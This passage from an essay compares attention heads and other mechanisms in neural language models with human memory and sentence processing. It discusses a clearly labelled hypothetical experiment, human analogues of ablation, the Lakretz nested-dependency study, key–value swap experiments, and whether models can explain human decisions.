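The gaze link and the error link are different claims. Suppose an attention head gives the right noun a weight of 0.6 and a competitor 0.4. Under the gaze link, people should spend 40% of their time looking at the competitor, and under the error link, they should choose it 40% of the time. A reader could easily look at the competitor that long without ever choosing it. If researchers pick the link after seeing the data, they can probably find one that fits. Shah and colleagues recommend testing several links, because agreement between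 them is stronger evidence than a good result from one.

### A worked example

The following design is an illustration. Nobody has run it, and the findings about the head are invented.

Suppose an attention head attends from a verb to its subject, but gives more weight to another noun if that noun resembles the subject. Real heads make comparable mistakes. *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (2026) reports that when models selected a lure instead of the target item, the relevant heads had nearly always attended to the wrong place.

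A useful test needs a kind of similarity that affects the attention head but that, according to a rival theory, should not affect people. "Similar nouns confuse people" would be a poor prediction to test, because almost every theory of memory makes it. *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (2026) also cites existing evidence for it, a 2009 study in which irrelevant speech disrupted people's recall of items by category more when the speech was related in meaning to the items.

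In a strict version of cue-based retrieval, a noun competes with the subject only to the extent that it matches the verb's cues. Consider two sentences:

- "The surgeon who said that the nurse was late was complaining."
- "The surgeon who said that the baker was late was complaining."

When readers reach "complaining", they need a singular subject that can complain. The nurse and the baker fit equally well, so the strict theory predicts that readers will confuse the surgeon with each of them equally often. But the head might give "nurse" a weight of 0.35 and "baker" a weight of 0.20, because its keys mix a noun's profession with the features that the verb requires. If people retrieve subjects in the same way, they should confuse the surgeon with the nurse more often than with the baker.

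Before testing people, the researchers should check that the head matters to the model. *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (2026) describes a suitable method for four heads in GPT-2 that link verbs with subjects. At the verb, the method lets these heads attend only to the subject or only to the distracting noun by hiding all other tokens. It compares the effect with that of doing the same to four random heads. In the invented case, forcing the head to attend to "surgeon" should make the model less likely to name the nurse when asked who was complaining. If it doesn't, other heads may be passing on the same information. In the working-memory study, sharpening the attention of the top three heads barely helped, but removing the distractors' content, regardless of which heads had written it, helped more.

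In the human experiment, people read each sentence one word at a time and then answer "Who was complaining?" The experiment measures the share of answers that name the wrong noun. Reading times would be harder to interpret because people can read faster after retrieving the wrong noun, as they do in agreement attraction.

"Nurse" and "baker" also differ in length and frequency. To control for this, the researchers add two sentences with a cook as the subject, so that "nurse" is the similar noun for the surgeon and "baker" for the cook. They also include surprisal at the verb in the analysis, from both the best inner layer and the last layer. The most important baseline is a rating of how similar the two nouns are. If this rating predicts errors as well as the head's weights do, the weights add no predictive value beyond it.

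The researchers also decide in advance how many people to test. Suppose the smallest difference they care about is between 10% and 14% wrong answers. To have a 90% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, they need roughly

(1.96 + 1.28)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.14 × 0.86) / 0.04² ≈ 1,380

answers in each condition. With 24 sentences per condition, that means 58 people. Answers from the same person or about the same sentence are not independent, so a cautious team might test 120. Before starting, they would publish the sentences, the choice of head, the analysis and the rules for excluding participants.

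Several results would count against the hypothesis:

- The error rates barely differ, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference excludes 4 percentage points. An interval from −2 to 6 points would settle nothing.
- The rates differ, but the similarity rating accounts for the difference. People would then be sensitive to similarity, with no sign that they resemble this head in particular.
- People make just as many mistakes when asked "Who was late?" The nurse is right next to "was late", so the head should rarely go wrong there. Equal errors would suggest that people simply mix up similar nouns when answering.

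If the prediction survives, the researchers can move to the fourth stage and recalculate the model's predictions with the head forced to attend to the subject. The altered model should predict people's errors less well. They should also repeat the test with separately trained models. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that a circuit's algorithm can stay fairly constant while the components that carry it out change. A hypothesis about people should therefore concern the confusion between similar nouns, not head 7 in layer 9 of one model.

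### What stands in for ablation in people

Researchers can run a model twice on the same sentence, with and without an attention head, and keep everything else the same. They can't repeat a sentence with a person in this way, because the first reading affects the second. Experiments on people therefore have to compare averages over different people or sentences. Also, no available intervention removes one mental operation and leaves the rest alone.

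The simplest intervention is to change the cues, for example by replacing "was complaining" with "was operating", which would favour the surgeon over the baker. This changes what the reader has to retrieve but leaves their ability to retrieve it intact, so it resembles changing the model's input more than removing an attention head.

With an eye tracker, researchers can come closer to removal by replacing "the surgeon" with a row of x's as soon as the reader's eyes move on, so that looking back is useless. If errors rise, readers had been relying on a second look, although a word that turns into x's may also distract them. The word may also still be in their memory, which a study of retrieval needs to disturb. Ablation, by contrast, leaves the text available to the model but removes one route by which the model uses it.

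A second task, such as remembering a string of digits while reading, interferes with more than memory. *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* cites a 2011 study that found neural evidence for a shared bottleneck limiting both how people take in a stimulus and how they select a response. A reader with digits to remember might make more mistakes because they have trouble reading the words, retrieving the subject or choosing an answer. Comparing the similar and dissimilar sentences under the same load helps, since a general slowdown should affect both.

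Researchers can stimulate the brain directly by holding a magnetic coil against the scalp, which briefly disturbs the activity beneath it. But the disturbance affects a very large number of neurons and can spread to connected regions. No one knows which neurons, if any, would correspond to the attention head in the example.

Even precise interventions on animals' brains are hard to interpret. Hu and colleagues describe zebra finch experiments in which temporarily silencing a brain region disrupted singing at once, while permanently destroying it caused only a temporary deficit. The sudden silencing had disturbed downstream circuits, so its effect did not show what the region itself contributed. A person with a long-standing brain injury may have recovered as the birds did. A model can also compensate when an attention head is ablated, but only within a single run, because its weights stay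 fixed and it cannot learn to work without the head.

Combining interventions can reveal more than using them one at a time. When mice prepare a movement, activity on both sides of the brain predicts it. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both, it did not recover before the movement was due. Apparently, each side could restore the other's activity. Researchers can run the same kind of test on pairs of attention heads, but in people they could only run much cruder versions.

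### Predicting something new

Most of the comparisons in earlier sections fit models to existing human data. This is useful, but with so many heads to choose from, some will match by luck. Testing the chosen head on held-out data guards against that, but a language model may still have learned the human results from published descriptions of the experiment. Researchers can avoid both problems by predicting the result of a new human experiment before running it, provided that the predicted result would be surprising if the hypothesis were false.

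Mechanisms found in networks have rarely led to new experiments on people. The clearest example is *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues, 2020), which concerns an LSTM, not an attention head. In earlier work, researchers had removed the 1,300 units of an English network one at a time and found only two that were crucial for carrying a subject's grammatical number across a long distance to its verb, one for singular subjects and one for plural ones. Other units also recorded number, but they switched to the number of each new noun. Lakretz and colleagues found a similarly sparse mechanism in Italian networks.

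A mechanism this small should have trouble with sentences like "The boy that the daughters near the woman love knows the farmer." While it is holding the number of "boy" for "knows", it can't also hold the number of "daughters" for "love". The short-range units can't help, because "woman" comes between "daughters" and "love". The network should therefore do worse on "love" than on "knows", although "boy" and "knows" are further apart. It did, choosing the wrong form of the inner verb more than half the time when the two subjects differed in number.

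Lakretz and colleagues then derived two predictions about people and tested them on 61 Italian speakers. Each participant read 540 sentences, shown one word every half-second, and pressed a key when they noticed an error. A third of the sentences contained a verb that was singular when it should have been plural, or the reverse.

When the subjects differed in number, people, too, missed more errors on the inner verb than on the outer one, which matched the first prediction. A simple theory based on distance would predict the opposite. Lakretz and colleagues note that errors on the inner verb are also hard to explain with theories in which a noun's number spreads through the structure of the sentence.

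The second prediction was that a noun between the inner subject and its verb would make the inner verb much harder. People made more errors with the extra noun, but it did not significantly increase the effect of mismatched subjects. People also stayed slightly above chance on the hardest sentences, where the network fell below chance. These error rates are not fully comparable because the network chose between two verb forms, while people had to notice a mistake and press a key. Someone reluctant to press the key would miss many mistakes without being misled by the wrong noun.

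Lakretz and colleagues accept that the differences cast doubt on a shared mechanism, but suggest that people may have a similar limit at a higher level, where they can handle two long-range relations but not three. Testing this would require another experiment. The study is still a good example of the method, because the mechanism led to a counterintuitive prediction that proved right and another that the data did not support.

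*France or Spain or Germany or France* (Boguraev, Yao and Mahowald, 2026) is a more recent but only partial case. It studies sentences that repeat a word without seeming redundant. For example, if Mary plans to study either philosophy, in France or Spain, or mathematics, in Germany or France, one can say that she will go to "France or Spain or Germany or France". In a completion task, 72.3% of people supplied the repeated word after this kind of context, compared with 28.2% after a plain list of the same countries.

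Language models also repeated the word, but much less when the context said "France or Germany" and the sentence to complete said "Germany or". Boguraev and colleagues attributed this to induction heads in Llama 2, which attended strongly to the repeated country when the order matched and much less when it didn't. They did not ablate the heads in this task, so the explanation is based on attention patterns.

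They also tested whether order matters to people. In a pooled sample of 326, 62.1% supplied the repeated word when the order of the second pair matched and 58.2% when it didn't, which was not a significant difference. With about 163 people in each group, the margin of error on that difference is roughly 11 percentage points, so people might ignore the order or be moderately sensitive to it. The researchers suspect that noisy data may be hiding an effect. The idea for the human test also came from the models' behaviour, which the analysis of the heads was used to explain, so the test was not a prediction from a known mechanism.

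### From human memory to transformers

Researchers can also start with a principle about people and look for it in a model. *Memory Retrieval in Transformers* (Dinh, Ding and colleagues, 2026) does this with Tulving and Thomson's (1973) encoding specificity principle. According to this principle, a cue helps people remember something to the extent that it matches what was present when they stored it. Someone who studied the word "cold" next to "ground" may recall it better when given "ground" than "hot", even though "hot" is normally more closely associated with "cold".

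Dinh and colleagues started from the parallel between attention and cue-based retrieval, in which keys index memory and values hold its content. To test this, they paired factual prompts with counterfactual prompts of the same length that called for different answers. While a model processed the factual prompt, they replaced its keys, its values or both with those from the counterfactual prompt.

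Replacing only the values made the models give the other prompt's answer in 50 to 90% of cases, depending on the model. Replacing both the keys and the values made them give it every time. Replacing only the keys did not make them switch to the other answer, but they gave the correct factual answer only 30 to 40% of the time. Dinh and colleagues compare this last result to having a word on the tip of one's tongue, where the memory exists but the search for it fails.

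The experiment confirms that keys and values play different roles, but the formula for attention already implies this. A head's output is a weighted average of values, so a model given all its values from another prompt should give that prompt's answer. The swaps also do not test the distinctive claim of encoding specificity, that the best cue for an item depends on how it was stored. A closer test would present the same fact alongside different words and check whether each version is easiest to retrieve when the cue is the words that accompanied it.

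Their other experiment comes closer to this. They took passages from well-known books that the models could continue word for word, and identified up to 20 keywords per book, such as "dormouse" and "caterpillar" for *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. They then set the attention keys for these words to zero in a few heads. In most models this harmed recall more than zeroing the keys for an equal number of random words, though the difference was not clear in the two Llama 2 models. In Olmo 2, where they changed every head, zeroing the keys for the keywords reduced recall sharply, while zeroing those for random words had little effect.

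Zeroing a word's key gives the word a score of 0 before the softmax, not a weight of 0, so Dinh and colleagues are wrong to describe it as equivalent to no attention to the word. If two other words have scores of 2 and 1, the word with the zeroed key still gets a weight of 0.09, and if their scores are −2 and −1, it gets 0.67. The intervention therefore distorts attention to the keywords and may sometimes increase it. The comparison also needs a stricter control than random words, many of which are words like "the" that give little information about which book the passage comes from. Other rare nouns and verbs from the same passage would be better.

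The study collected no human data, so its conclusion that attention aligns with human memory goes beyond its evidence. The study does show how a theory about people can suggest an experiment on a model. To complete the comparison, researchers would have to give people and models the same material to store and the same cues.

### Can a model explain a human decision?

Suppose a language model correctly predicts that someone will turn down a gamble and adds that the person is afraid of losing money. Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, argues that the model has predicted the choice and given a plausible reason, but has not yet explained the decision. A system that predicts choices by any method and then invents a fitting reason would do equally well.

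The same choice can have several causes. Someone who is given £100 and then offered a bet with an even chance of winning £110 or losing £100 might refuse because losses hurt more than gains please, or because they dislike any uncertainty. To distinguish these causes, a researcher could offer other people a choice between £100 for certain and an even chance of £210 or nothing. The final amounts are the same, but no outcome is described as a loss. People who dislike only uncertainty should choose the same way in both cases, while people who are especially sensitive to losses should take the second bet more readily.

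Wang would accept a model as an explanation only if researchers state what it is meant to explain, rule out weaker accounts (such as a model that predicts choices but invents the reasons for them), use evidence suited to the claim, and limit the conclusion to the people and tasks tested. Looking inside the model is not enough, because even if a component represents losses and drives the prediction, the person may have decided on other grounds.

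One objection is that people's accounts of their own choices are unreliable too, so it is unfair to demand more of a model. Wang replies that psychologists don't take those accounts at face value either. This is a good reply, because people in the choice-blindness experiments readily defended choices they had not made. Another objection is that an accurate model may be more useful than a less accurate theory that people can understand. Wang accepts this, but a prediction isn't an explanation just because it is useful.

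Serre and Pavlick (2025) make the same distinction in *From Prediction to Understanding*. They cite a study in which models trained on simulated orbits predicted them accurately but failed on related physics problems, apparently because the models had not learned Newton's laws. They also discuss Centaur, a model trained on people's choices in psychology experiments. Even without any information about the task, it could sometimes predict choices from patterns in earlier ones.

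Yet Serre and Pavlick think that mechanisms in networks can advance brain science even if brains work differently, because these mechanisms suggest experiments. For example, adding one direction to a language model's internal vectors can turn "good" into "bad", and adding another can turn it into the Spanish "bueno". If human concepts are organised similarly, researchers should be able to recover such relations by adding and subtracting patterns of brain activity. *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis* (2023) adds that networks, unlike psychological theories, perform visual tasks and so make predictions for any image, which gives researchers many ways to prove them wrong.

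A network can also help researchers when no one understands its mechanism. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes a network trained on about 13,000 problems involving risky choices. It captured regularities that all 21 existing theories had missed, including ways the value people place on an option depends on its context. When such a network predicts people's behavior well and a theory doesn't, researchers know the theory is missing something they could find.

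The two sides disagree less than it first appears, since Wang explicitly credits models with suggesting hypotheses. How useful models are for this remains uncertain. A large model has thousands of heads, and anyone who derives enough predictions from them will occasionally be right. A fair test would compare these predictions with those psychologists make without looking inside a network, but nobody has enough cases to do this. One of Lakretz and colleagues' two predictions succeeded, and the test of word order was inconclusive.
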